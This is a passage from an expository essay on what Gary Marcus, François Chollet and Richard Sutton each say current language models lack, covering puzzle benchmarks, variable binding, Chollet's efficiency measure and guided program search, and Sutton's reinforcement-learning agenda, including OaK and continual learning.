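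Claude 3.7 Sonnet, writing out its reasoning, nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes at least 31 moves. It succeeded less than 80% of the time with seven disks (127 moves) and hardly ever with eight (255 moves). In the river puzzle it failed with only three pairs of people, which takes 11 moves. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the models nearly always failed, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method didn't help much.

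Occasional slips don't seem to explain the collapse. An 80% success rate over 127 moves means an error rate of about 0.2% per move, and at that rate the model should have solved about 64% of the eight-disk puzzles.

Alex Lawsen, a researcher at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, soon replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. He pointed out that the longest solutions didn't fit within the limit on how much the models could write. He also noticed that the river puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so the Apple team had marked models wrong for not solving it. When he asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, the models he tried wrote it correctly.

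Lawsen was right about the river puzzle. His point about length is weaker, because at roughly ten tokens per move, the 64,000-token limit matters only from about 13 disks, and performance collapsed at eight. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) retested both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. When given only solvable river puzzles, models solved some with more than 100 pairs. In the Tower of Hanoi, models still struggled at around eight disks, even when they could work through it a few moves at a time.

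By November 2025, Meyerson and colleagues had solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single error (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, and gave it the strategy in the instructions. Each call to the model proposed one move, and they chose the move by a vote across several calls. Ordinary software tracked the disks and discarded badly formed answers. A model with a code interpreter can solve the puzzle more easily by running the standard program, which is a few lines long and works for any number of disks.

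Language-model systems now solve such puzzles, but the methods that work best rely on software around the model. Marcus can fairly say he recommended this. The puzzles are much weaker evidence that language models can't reason, since few people could write out 255 moves without a mistake either.

### Can a network learn variables by itself?

The main objection to Marcus is that networks can learn to use variables, so nobody has to build them in. Today's language models pass one of his own tests from the 1990s. He trained a network on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a lily is a lily", then gave it "a blicket is a". A person would answer "blicket", but the network didn't.

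Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic found part of the reason in 2022. During training, language models develop what the team called induction heads, components that find an earlier appearance of the current token and copy whatever came after it. In "a blicket is a", an induction head finds the first "a" and copies "blicket". Induction heads also work on random strings of tokens, so the model can't simply have memorised the answers.

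Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked inside Meta's Llama 3 70B while it completed ABA and ABB patterns like those in the baby experiment. They found that early layers replace the tokens with something like the variables A and B, middle layers predict which variable should come next, and later layers look up the token that variable stands for. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a network on short programs in which one variable may take its value from another. The network guessed at first, then used a crude shortcut, and finally learned to follow the chain from variable to variable.

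Marcus's reply dates from 2001, when he wrote in *Relations between Variables* that a network that copies any input is carrying out an algebraic rule, with essentially the same wiring as a copying circuit in a computer chip. On this view, Yang and colleagues have found symbol manipulation inside a neural network, which supports his theory of what abstract thought requires.

That is a good defence of the theory, but it weakens his advice to engineers. If ordinary training produces variables when a task needs them, companies have less reason to add symbolic machinery. Marcus can still argue that learned variables are less reliable than built-in ones, and the Tower of Hanoi results from 2025 are consistent with that, but more training could make learned variables more reliable.

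### What would not count as neurosymbolic?

A neurosymbolic system combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or programs. Marcus now uses the term broadly. He told Greene that the harness around a language model is symbolic AI because it contains loops, conditions and code interpreters. He called Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, neurosymbolic and the most impressive system he had seen. He has also called AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, neurosymbolic.

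Under this definition, almost every AI product is neurosymbolic. Even a plain chatbot needs an ordinary program to pick each token and run the model again, and the tokens are symbols. Marcus saw this problem in 2001, when he wrote that what matters is what a system does with symbols, and that arguing over whether networks use them is pointless.

The word would exclude more systems if it applied only when explicit rules do part of the reasoning. A language model that multiplies two numbers by running a program would then qualify, because the interpreter does the arithmetic, but one that multiplies them in its own written steps would not. A model that was trained with a proof checker and now runs without it wouldn't qualify either, because the rules shaped its weights but aren't applied when it answers.

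This narrower definition would make Marcus's claim testable, because researchers could remove the interpreter and measure how much worse the system performed. Improvements to a harness don't always involve symbols. For example, the harness that greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score on one of Chollet's tests did so by preserving the model's earlier reasoning, which is text the network itself wrote.

Outsiders often can't run such a comparison. When OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results in October 2026, Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, complained that the company hadn't explained its method. The model might have written each proof in a single attempt before Lean, a program that verifies proofs, checked it, or it might have revised the proof over many rounds of checking with Lean. Marcus said the system could be a real step towards AGI or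 just a clever use of Lean that wouldn't work outside mathematics. His complaint is fair, but the results also can't count as evidence for his own view until OpenAI says more.

The industry has carried out only part of Marcus's 2020 programme, even if every agent with a code interpreter counts towards it. Agents have symbolic tools and can keep records in files, but most of their general knowledge is still in the neural network's weights, and the network usually determines which programs they write and what they record. Marcus had expected explicit knowledge and explicit models of the situation to play a much larger part.

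### Marcus's predictions

Marcus's best-known forecast is the title of his March 2022 essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". ChatGPT came out eight months later and GPT-4 followed in March 2023, so the title was badly wrong as a description of the field. He told Hoffmann that the essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to AGI, a claim that is still open. In 2024, companies did find that larger pretraining runs improved their models less than they had hoped, and they turned to reasoning training and tools. Marcus counts this as support. But reasoning training, like pretraining, improves a neural network by adjusting its weights, so the shift supports his doubts about scaling more than his belief in symbols.

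The one mistake he admits about ChatGPT is not expecting it to become so popular. He did expect it to hallucinate, and he told Hoffmann that hallucinations would limit how much money companies could make. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays an October report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections. The shortfall fits his expectation, but competition or overconfident projections could also have caused it.

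Marcus has also offered bets. In June 2022, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, challenged Musk over his forecasts about AGI. Musk didn't take the bet. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, accepted a different one in December 2024. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027:

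- follow a new film and answer questions about it
- do the same for a new novel
- write short biographies and obituaries without hallucinating
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a user who isn't an expert
- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
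- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar
- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize
- turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

AI must produce the books, screenplays and discoveries with little or no human involvement. Brundage can win only if AI fails at no more than two tasks, so it has to manage at least one of these three even if it does everything else on the list. Brundage gives $20,000 to charity if he loses, while Marcus gives $2,000 if Brundage wins. At those odds, the bet makes sense for Brundage only if he thinks his chance of winning is above about 91%. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

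The bet is still open, with about a year left. Marcus also predicted that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, and *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of that year's forecasts, judged him correct. The bet has become much closer in 2026, as models can now work out unfamiliar games and AI companies publish long proofs that computers have checked. The discovery task may depend on how the judges interpret "little or no human involvement". The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the sort of result Brundage needs, but Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months.

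## What does Chollet say is missing?

Chollet thinks language models are very skilled but learn new skills inefficiently. Like Marcus, he wants neural networks to work with explicit programs. But he starts from the problem of how to test whether a machine is intelligent or has just had a lot of practice.

### Skill and intelligence

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that AI researchers had been measuring the wrong thing when they treated a high score at chess or a video game as progress towards intelligence. This is reasonable with people because nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, and could have used it to learn other things. A chess program may have no such ability. Its programmers studied the game and worked out how a machine could play it, so Chollet credits the intelligence to them and regards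 the program as its product.

Chollet argued that developers can increase a system's skill in two ways without making it more intelligent. They can build in the knowledge, as when a programmer lists the right move for every position in noughts and crosses. Or they can supply so much training data that nearly every situation the system faces resembles one in the data. One of his examples was OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019 after playing the equivalent of about 45,000 years. When OpenAI let the public play against it, within days some players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably.

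Chollet thinks a test of intelligence has to make the system learn a wide range of unfamiliar tasks. In his view, people start with a small stock of core knowledge, such as basic notions of objects and number, and a general ability to build on it. He rejects the common views of the human mind as a collection of special-purpose programs or as a blank slate.

### The formula

Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of built-in knowledge and experience. In simplified form, his formula is:

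intelligence = average over tasks of [value × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

The average covers all the tasks in a chosen range, such as board games, and each task has a level of skill that the system must reach. The other terms are:

- Value is how much weight the person doing the measuring gives to a task.
- Generalisation difficulty is how much of the solution the training examples leave out. It is 0 if the simplest program that fits the examples also solves the task, and close to 1 if that program is almost no help.
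- Priors are how much of the solution the system had before training.
- Experience is how much information about the solution the system receives during training that it doesn't already have.

Chollet measures the last three relative to the length of the shortest computer program that does the task well enough.

Suppose two systems learn a card game from the same examples and end up playing equally well. The generalisation difficulty is 0.8, and both systems had 10% of the solution built in. The first takes in everything useful in one pass, so its experience is 0.1. The second absorbs so little that it needs seven passes. Information that it failed to absorb counts again each time, so its experience is 0.7. With a value of 1, the results are:

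first system: 0.8 / (0.1 + 0.1) = 4

second system: 0.8 / (0.1 + 0.7) = 1

By this measure, the first system is four times as intelligent for this game, although a test of skill would rate them the same. The formula also shows why a system can't score highly by getting its skill from built-in solutions or exhaustive training data. A program with the whole solution built in has priors of 1, so its ratio can't be higher than 1. If the training examples cover every possible situation, the generalisation difficulty is 0, and so is the ratio.

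The figures in this example are invented, and nobody could measure real ones exactly. They depend on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something, and mathematicians have proved that no general method can compute it. Even a rough estimate for a language model would require knowing how much of its training text is relevant to the task. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022), which adopts Chollet's definition, notes that researchers can quantify the definition's terms in different ways. Two careful researchers could therefore rank the same systems differently.

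Taken literally, the definition also makes the first system's ratio of 4 impossible for any program that makes no random choices. Kolmogorov complexity ignores computing time, so anything such a program can work out from its starting state and its data counts as information it already had. If it ends up with the solution, its priors and experience must therefore add up to roughly 1 or more, whereas the first system got only 10% of the solution from its designers and 10% from the examples. The formula is more useful as a list of what a fair test has to control for than as an equation to calculate with.

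### Two kinds of abstraction

Efficient learning depends on abstraction, which means finding what different situations have in common and applying it to new situations. Chollet distinguishes two kinds of abstraction.

Continuous abstraction compares things by how similar they are. Handwritten sevens all differ slightly, but a neural network can learn to group them because each is much more like the other sevens than like a four. Chollet thinks perception and intuition work this way.

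Discrete abstraction means comparing the structure of things step by step to find an exact match. A program that sorts names and one that sorts prices may contain the same procedure, although names and prices have little in common. A programmer who notices this can write the procedure once and use it for both.

Chollet objects that deep learning supplies mainly the continuous kind. Training makes many small adjustments to a network's weights, which works well when a small change in the method makes a small change in the result. Programs often don't behave like this. Changing a plus sign to a minus sign in a program that adds up a bill makes the program useless, and there is no half-changed version for training to pass through. A network can approximate the program if it sees enough examples, but the approximation may fail on cases unlike them.

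In 2024, Chollet illustrated this with a simple code that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Language models could decode messages that used shifts common on the internet but failed with other shifts. They had apparently learned what to do for particular shifts without learning a single procedure that works for any shift.

This is close to Marcus's complaint about even and odd numbers, and the same evidence counts against its strong form. Yang and colleagues found that a language model can develop something like variables during ordinary training. Chollet doesn't need to deny that, because his claim is about efficiency. By his measure, a network would still be a poor learner if it needed millions of examples to learn a procedure that a programmer could write down after seeing three.

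### Guided program search

Chollet proposes searching for programs directly, with a neural network guiding the search. He set out this approach with Mike Knoop, his co-founder at the ARC Prize Foundation and Ndea. Their article, *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024), argued that deep learning alone wasn't enough for Chollet's puzzles. Program synthesis can work from very few examples, because a short program that reproduces three examples exactly probably hasn't done so by luck. Its weakness is the huge number of possible programs to search.

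Take a puzzle that shows three pairs of coloured grids and asks for the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. A system of the kind Chollet wants would solve it roughly like this:

1. The system starts with a library of small functions. One might find the separate shapes in a grid, another might pick the largest item from a list, and another might change a colour.
2. A neural network looks at the examples and estimates which functions are likely to help.
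3. A search procedure combines the likeliest functions into candidate programs and runs them on the examples.
4. It discards every program that gets an example wrong, and keeps the shortest of those that remain.
5. The system runs that program on a new grid to get its answer.
6. If the same combination of functions keeps appearing in successful programs, the system adds it to the library as a new function.

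Choosing from 100 functions at each of five steps gives 100^5, or ten billion, possible programs. If the network narrows the choice to five functions at each step, only 3,125 are left. Chess players do something similar when they consider a few promising moves and then calculate what would follow from each.

The last step is meant to let the system take on harder problems over time. If it stores "find the shapes, then pick the largest" as one function, a five-step program that uses both operations becomes a four-step program. There are only about 100 million four-step programs to search, even without the network's help. In a 2025 talk that The Decoder reported, Chollet compared such a system to a software engineer who builds on existing tools and code.

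Puzzles suit this method because they have exact answers, so the system can reject a program after one mistake. Case and Danger tried program search on real data, which is noisier, with an extension of AlexNot, their system without neural networks. They report that it rediscovered known equations in physics, the life sciences and business from sparse measurements over time. That takes the approach beyond puzzles, though the answer was still a short formula that a computer could check against data. An equivalent check for a legal argument or a novel is much harder to imagine.

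Language models have started doing something similar to guided program search. When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run code while it played unfamiliar games, the model wrote tools for each game, including search algorithms and planners. In one maze game, it first wrote a program to find routes, then one to handle combat and another to predict how patrols would move. It also used code to check its predictions against what happened in the game.

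Here a neural network proposed programs and an interpreter ran them, much as Chollet recommended. But the neural network was a language model, and it didn't need to be given a special library first. The main part of his design still missing was the last step, collecting tools and reusing them in new games, since the tools and libraries were specific to each game. If a future model can do this, the remaining difference from Chollet's design will mostly be efficiency.

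### What Ndea has disclosed

Chollet and Knoop started Ndea to build such a system after Chollet left Google, where he had worked for about ten years, according to The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI*. The company's profile at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, lists 2024 as its founding year and a team of 15. It describes the goal as a factory for scientific advances. Ndea would first develop AGI, then use it to invent and sell new things in fields such as drug discovery and energy.

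Chollet has described a more ambitious method than "deep learning plus program search" suggests. Summify's *François Chollet*, a machine-generated summary of a 2026 interview, describes Ndea's research as a new branch of machine learning whose models should come closer to optimal than those of deep learning. "Optimal" here presumably means as simple as possible and able to learn from as little data as possible. These descriptions give the company's direction but include no system or test result that outsiders could examine. For now, the best evidence about guided program search comes from other people's systems.

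### How Chollet's view of language models has changed

In June 2024, Chollet told Patel that a language model is essentially a store of memorised programs. In his view, a prompt fetches a program from the store, and training on more data adds more programs. The model can therefore become more useful without getting any better at a task for which it has no program, so scaling increases its skill but leaves its intelligence about the same.

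He partly changed his mind that December, when o3, a reasoning-trained model from OpenAI, did well on his first set of puzzles. Chollet accepted that o3 could adapt to unfamiliar tasks as earlier GPT models could not. In January 2025 he wrote that a system that passes this test has some fluid intelligence, an ability to handle new problems that goes beyond memorised skill, but that passing is little guide to how much it has.

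Chollet thinks the difference is test-time adaptation, in which a system changes its behaviour to fit the task in front of it, for example by updating its weights on the puzzle's own examples or by trying out different chains of thought. The Decoder reports that he says the shift to this approach came in 2024 and credits it with major progress on difficult tests. OpenAI hadn't disclosed how o3 worked, but Chollet guessed that it was searching through possible chains of thought, which would make it a program search with instructions in ordinary language. That interpretation let him accept the result and keep most of his theory.

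Chollet still thought little of pretraining by itself. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, an invited talk at a NeurIPS workshop, he said that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization" (Chollet, 2025).

In 2026, Chollet raised two objections to the high scores of newer systems. eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* describes complaints from some critics that his new game test, ARC-AGI-3, was unfair to the models. Chollet replied that the models do well only when people build elaborate prompts and harnesses for them, so the people are supplying the intelligence. He also told Fast Company that developers were trying to guess every possible task in advance and train on it, according to an extract in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*. He called this "preemptive brute forcing" and expected it to work on the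 game test too, though at greater cost.

GPT-6 Astra's results in September 2026 tested both objections. The first hardly applies to its best score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) explains that the harness behind that score relies on documented features that any developer can use. These features help the model remember but don't include instructions on how to play. The second objection is harder to settle because outsiders don't know which games OpenAI used in training.

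Chollet said that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). He also reviewed ARC Prize's post on Astra before publication. ARC Prize described Astra as meaningful progress towards generalisation but did not call it AGI, partly because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, which the real world often lacks. Knoop wrote that the evidence for calling it AGI was still missing.

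### Does efficiency matter?

Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of the levels, in the harness that preserved its reasoning. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models learned to finish the games. Under Chollet's definition, Astra's efficiency matters more than its score, because actions measure how much experience a player needs. The result also makes two older objections to the definition more pressing.

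One objection to Chollet is that learning efficiency may not matter much if skill is broad and cheap. A company pays to train a model once and can then run millions of copies. If the model can already do a customer's accounts, the customer has no reason to care how many tokens it took to learn. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it.

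A supporter of Chollet can reply that no training set covers everything. Jobs keep producing situations with no close precedent, and science consists largely of such situations, so a system that can't learn quickly will fail where people need it most. This is a good reason to measure efficiency, but it doesn't show that a machine must learn as efficiently as a person during training to help make new discoveries. Language models trained on far more text than anyone could read have helped prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove.

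Chollet's formula also measures only how efficiently a system uses information. He discusses computing power, time, energy and risk separately. A machine that takes a week in a data centre to learn a rule from three examples would therefore get the same score as one that learns it from the same three examples in a second. People probably still use far less energy than machines. ARC Prize estimates that a player's brain uses about 0.067 cents' worth of electricity per game.

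The other objection, often made by supporters of language models, is that pretraining plays the same role as evolution, which shaped the human brain over hundreds of millions of years but is not counted as part of a baby's experience. On this view, a model's experience of a task begins only when it first sees the task.

Chollet's formula has both priors and experience in the denominator, so pretraining would still count against a system's efficiency if it were treated as a prior. But it could count for much less. Experience includes information that the model saw many times before absorbing it, while a prior includes only the part of the finished weights that helps with the task. For an unfamiliar game, that might be little more than what a person brings to it, such as the idea that walls block movement. If so, Astra would be at least as efficient as people at learning these games.

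The comparison with evolution has a weakness, though. Evolution passes on its results through the genome, whose roughly three billion letters fit into less than a gigabyte, too little space for solutions to thousands of particular games. The weights of a large language model can take up hundreds of gigabytes and may well include methods for games very similar to those in a test.

So whether Astra learns as efficiently as a person depends heavily on its training data. If OpenAI trained it on many games of the same kind, it began with far more relevant knowledge than the human players, so its low number of actions is less impressive. If not, Astra is strong evidence that a language model can acquire the efficiency Chollet says is missing. Researchers could find out more by testing it on kinds of games that nobody had thought of when its training ended.

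### Chollet's forecasts

Chollet said in the June 2024 conversation with Patel that OpenAI had set back progress to AGI by five to ten years. He argued that OpenAI had led other companies to stop publishing their most advanced research, and that excitement about language models had drawn money and people away from other approaches. He said this before o3 and all the results that changed his mind. Nobody can check the claim directly, because it compares the real world with one in which OpenAI acted differently. His later statements make it harder to believe, because much of the progress that surprised him came from the language models he had blamed for the delay.

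He has since shortened his AGI forecast. In August 2025, he said his estimate of the time left until AGI had fallen from about ten years to about five, or around 2030. In 2026, he correctly expected that models would come to score well on the game test. He had also said this would be harder than with the earlier puzzles, but Astra got nearly full marks within six months of the test's launch in March. Pixel Magazine reports that he then moved his forecast earlier again.

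## What does Sutton say is missing?

Sutton thinks language models lack experience, by which he means encountering the consequences of their actions. Chollet asks how much experience a system needs to learn a task. Sutton's complaint is more basic, because nothing that happens while people use a language model changes its weights.

### His argument to Patel

Sutton told Patel in a September 2025 interview that pretraining teaches a model what people tend to write in a given situation, which isn't the same as learning what will happen. For instance, a model trained on thousands of recipes can write a plausible next instruction, but it gets no feedback on whether the cake rose. In Sutton's view, the people who wrote the text had a model of the world, and the language model only mimics them.

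Sutton also says that language models lack ground truth, an outcome that shows whether an output was right. A weather forecaster can check a forecast against the next day's weather, but a chatbot usually has no such check because nothing in its set-up defines what it should have written to a user. Sutton links this to his complaint about goals, since without a goal no answer is better than any other.

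Patel objected that a model will predict a user's reply if asked. Sutton agreed that the model would answer, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the user then wrote something else. He uses "surprise" to mean a change in what the system expects next time, and he sees no such change in a language model.

Sutton's claim about prediction is too strong. Pretraining text includes match results, instrument readings and program error messages, and a model can't predict an error message well without predicting what a computer will do. Ordinary software could even apply the pretraining penalty to whatever a user or tool sends back, to measure how badly the model predicted it. But nearly all products leave the weights unchanged afterward. His argument is much stronger as a complaint that models don't learn during use than as a claim about what they can predict.

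By June 2026, Sutton was distinguishing more carefully between systems. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports his view that, to make discoveries, a system must produce different options, test them and keep what works (variation, evaluation and selective retention). He said ordinary generative AI lacks the evaluation step. But he accepted that AlphaProof, which finds formal proofs, and Claude Code are capable of true discovery, because a proof checker or a program's tests can evaluate what they produce.

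A month later he told a conference in Shanghai that language models have no reward and basically can't tell true from false, according to the text of his speech in 经济学家圈's *萨顿：现在的 AI 还不算真智能* (2026). Claude Code runs on a language model, so the two statements are consistent only if the second is about models without such checks. Even Claude Code retains little in Sutton's sense. It keeps a program that passes its tests, but the work doesn't change the model's weights.

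### Why training can't cover everything

Sutton and Javed want learning to continue because of what they call the big world hypothesis. According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, they think the world is too large for any AI model to learn everything in advance. The world contains other minds, and Javed told Sequoia Capital that two equally complex systems can't fully model each other. Any system therefore has to rely on approximations, and it should keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in. When Patel brought up new employees, who become useful by learning what their clients prefer and how the company works, Sutton replied that nobody could have taught them all of that in advance.

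For the same reason, Sutton calls it a big mistake to rely on synthetic data, which developers generate with software once they run short of human text. Javed gave the example of a drone that finds its way by echoes, like a bat. Generating the right data would require someone who understands echolocation, whereas a drone that learned from its own flights wouldn't need that expert. Sequoia's Sonya Huang pointed out that some self-driving companies train mostly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers had to keep noticing and correcting the simulator's errors, and he wants the agent to do that itself.

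The hypothesis is a good argument for adapting after training. It doesn't show that the weights have to change, because a company can instead give the model a document describing its clients.

### Learning from reward

Sutton's alternative starts with an agent, which is anything that acts in pursuit of a goal. At each moment it receives an observation, takes an action and gets a reward, a number that measures how good the moment was. Wang (2025), in *AI is entering its 'era of experience'*, reports that Sutton considers an agent intelligent to the extent that it can predict and control these signals, particularly the reward. In chess the reward might be 1 for the winning move and 0 for every other move. For a squirrel it might depend on finding nuts.

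He described four parts of an agent to Patel. Perception turns observations into a state, the agent's sense of where it is now. A policy chooses an action in each state. A value function estimates how much reward will follow from a state. A transition model predicts what an action will lead to.

Sutton's best-known contribution is temporal-difference learning, a way to train the value function. Suppose a player values its current position, s, at V(s) = 0.5. It moves, gets no reward, and reaches a position s' that it values at V(s') = 0.8. With a discount of 0.9, value that lies one step away counts for 90% as much. The update is:

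error = reward + discount × V(s') − V(s) = 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22

new V(s) = V(s) + step size × error = 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.22 = 0.522

The position turned out to be better than the player thought, so its value rises slightly. The step size of 0.1 keeps one lucky move from changing the estimate too much. The same error can also adjust the policy, making the move more likely next time.

All of this can happen before the game ends. If the player learned only from the final result, a blunder on move 60 could count against a good move on move 20. With temporal-difference learning, the good move gets credit as soon as the position improves. The credit also spreads backwards, because the player now updates its estimate for any earlier position that leads to s towards a higher number. Sutton told Patel that founding a company works the same way. The money may be ten years off, but progress makes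 success seem more likely, and that rewards the steps that led to the progress.

Gerald Tesauro used the method in the early 1990s for a backgammon program that played at about the level of the best human players. But the agent is learning one guess from another, and Sutton and Barto warn in their textbook that combining the method with some other common techniques can make the estimates grow without limit.

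Patel also doubted that one number could carry enough information to learn a job. Sutton answered that most learning would come from observations, which train the transition model at every step, with or without a reward.

### From the Alberta Plan to OaK

Sutton, Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski turned these ideas into a twelve-step research programme in "The Alberta Plan" (2022). The early steps concern learning continually from a single stream of data and finding useful features in it. Later steps add prediction, control and planning, then combine them in complete prototype agents. The last step is to build a machine that makes a person more capable.

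"Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), by Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, describes what such agents might do. A health assistant could monitor someone for months through wearable devices, with rewards based on measurements such as sleep or heart rate. Silver and Sutton call such rewards grounded because they come from what happens to the person rather than from a judge's opinion of the advice.

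OaK, short for "options and knowledge", is Sutton's design for the agent itself. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) lists its special features: every component learns continually, every weight has its own step size, and the agent keeps creating new abstractions. It creates them in five steps, which might look like this for a household robot:

1. It constructs a feature, a number that describes some aspect of its situation, such as how far a door is open.
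2. It sets itself a subtask based on the feature, in this case to get the door open.
3. It learns an option that solves the subtask. An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop.
4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts the state the robot will end up in and the reward it will collect on the way.
5. It plans by comparing sequences of options instead of single movements.

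Options make it much easier to plan far ahead. A trip across a house may take a robot 10,000 small movements, and with ten choices for each there are 10^10,000 possible sequences. If five options cover the same trip, and the robot has ten to choose from each time, there are only 100,000.

According to 胡, Sutton said in Shanghai that the agent should have complete power to define its own subtasks, rather than getting a list from its designers. He also criticised world models that work as low-level physics simulators. He wants a world model that can answer questions such as "If I take this job, will I be happy?"

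### The parts that don't work yet

Nobody has built OaK at scale. Sutton acknowledged in a May 2026 lecture that "we don't have it yet", and said this was the main reason he couldn't show large examples (The Tech, 2026). The Decoder names reliable continual learning as the main unsolved prerequisite. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that continual deep learning, the second step of the Alberta Plan, is almost the most important step because it makes everything else possible.

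Sutton also says planning with a learned model is missing. He told Sequoia that the field has no examples of it, though he admitted there might be a counterexample. There are several, including DeepMind's MuZero, which learned its own model of Go and Atari games and planned with it, and V-JEPA 2-AC, which did the same with a robot arm. Javed's narrower claim, that no system yet plans this way using abstractions it has discovered for itself, is easier to defend.

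Sutton thinks generalisation is a problem too. Gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting weights, finds a solution to the problems in the training data, but he told Patel that nothing in it favours solutions that carry over well to new situations. When a network does generalise well, he credits researchers who tried different designs until one worked. He doesn't accept language models' success at olympiad mathematics as a counterexample, because outsiders don't know what was in their training data. His caution is fair, but it also makes his claim very hard to refute with any large model.

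### Networks that stop learning

Continual learning can fail through catastrophic forgetting, where new training damages what a network has already learned, or through loss of plasticity, where the network gradually becomes worse at learning anything new.

Dohare, Sutton and colleagues demonstrated the second failure in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a network to tell apart two categories from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They then trained it on another pair, and repeated this for thousands of pairs, resetting only the output layer each time. The pairs didn't get harder on average, yet with one step size the network's accuracy fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% on the 2,000th. That is about the accuracy of a linear network, which can't learn any intermediate features.

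They saw the same thing in reinforcement learning. A simulated four-legged robot got better at walking for about three million training steps, then got worse, and after 20 million it failed in every attempt.

Their remedy, continual backpropagation, replaces a tiny fraction of the units that contribute little to the network's output with new ones. Each new unit starts with random incoming weights, so it can detect something new, and outgoing weights of zero, so it doesn't disturb what the network already does. With this change, the network learned late tasks just as well as early ones.

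The image experiment never retested the networks on old pairs, so it shows a fix for loss of plasticity but not for forgetting. Because the networks were small, it also leaves open how severe either problem is in large language models.

Sutton told Sequoia that forgetting is "totally curable" as well. He would give each weight its own step size and have the system learn the right sizes, so that most weights would hardly change when a new example arrives. Oak Lab's first research post develops this idea, according to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack to build his own AI*. For example, a program might predict ice cream sales from the temperature and the roll of a die. Corrections to the temperature weight tend to go in the same direction, so its step size grows. Corrections to the die's weight go in random directions, so its step size shrinks and the program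 stops learning from noise. In Oak Lab's tests, the new version for neural networks found the real pattern, while standard training fit the noise. The company hasn't yet shown that this works in a large model.

In 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta applied a similar idea to language models. They gave a model a large set of memory slots and updated only the few that the model used unusually heavily for a new fact. After the model had learned a batch of new facts, its score on an older set of questions fell by 11%. The score fell by 89% when they updated all the weights, and by 71% when they used a common method that trains a small set of added weights. This supports Sutton's view that updates should be selective, but he regards language models as the wrong place to start.

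Several start-ups are now working on the problem. Fortune (2026) names Adaption Labs, Core Automation and Silver's Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build a system that learns without human data. Former Google and Apple researchers founded another, Trajectory, in May 2026. At the time, companies were still struggling to make products that learn from their errors in real time, according to *Former Google and Apple Researchers Launch a Startup to Build AI's Missing Feedback Loop* (2026).

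### Can imitation be a starting point?

Patel answered Sutton a week after the interview, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025). He accepted that today's models learn inefficiently, depend on a limited supply of human data and can't learn on the job. But he argued that imitation prepares a model to learn from reward. He compared human data to fossil fuels, which will run out but which civilisation needed before it could develop solar panels.

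The practical case for pretraining before reinforcement learning is strong, because an agent learns little if it never gets a reward. A network with random weights and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10^50 tries. A pretrained model gets some answers right from the start, and reinforcement learning can then make those more likely.

Patel also called imitation a form of reinforcement learning in which each attempt is one token long, which is less convincing. A reinforcement learning agent finds out only how well its own action did, and that action changes what it sees afterwards. In imitation, the training software shows the model the right token, and the model's guess doesn't affect what comes next. Patel's main argument doesn't depend on this comparison.

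Sutton gave Patel two answers in the interview. The first was that knowledge can't be a starting point unless something defines what is true, and language models have no such definition. But a reward can supply one later, as it does when a model trains on problems with checkable answers. His second answer drew on history. He expects researchers who start from human knowledge to become attached to it and lose to those who don't. This prediction about researchers is not a technical reason why a pretrained network couldn't go on learning. His own paper with Silver features AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more.

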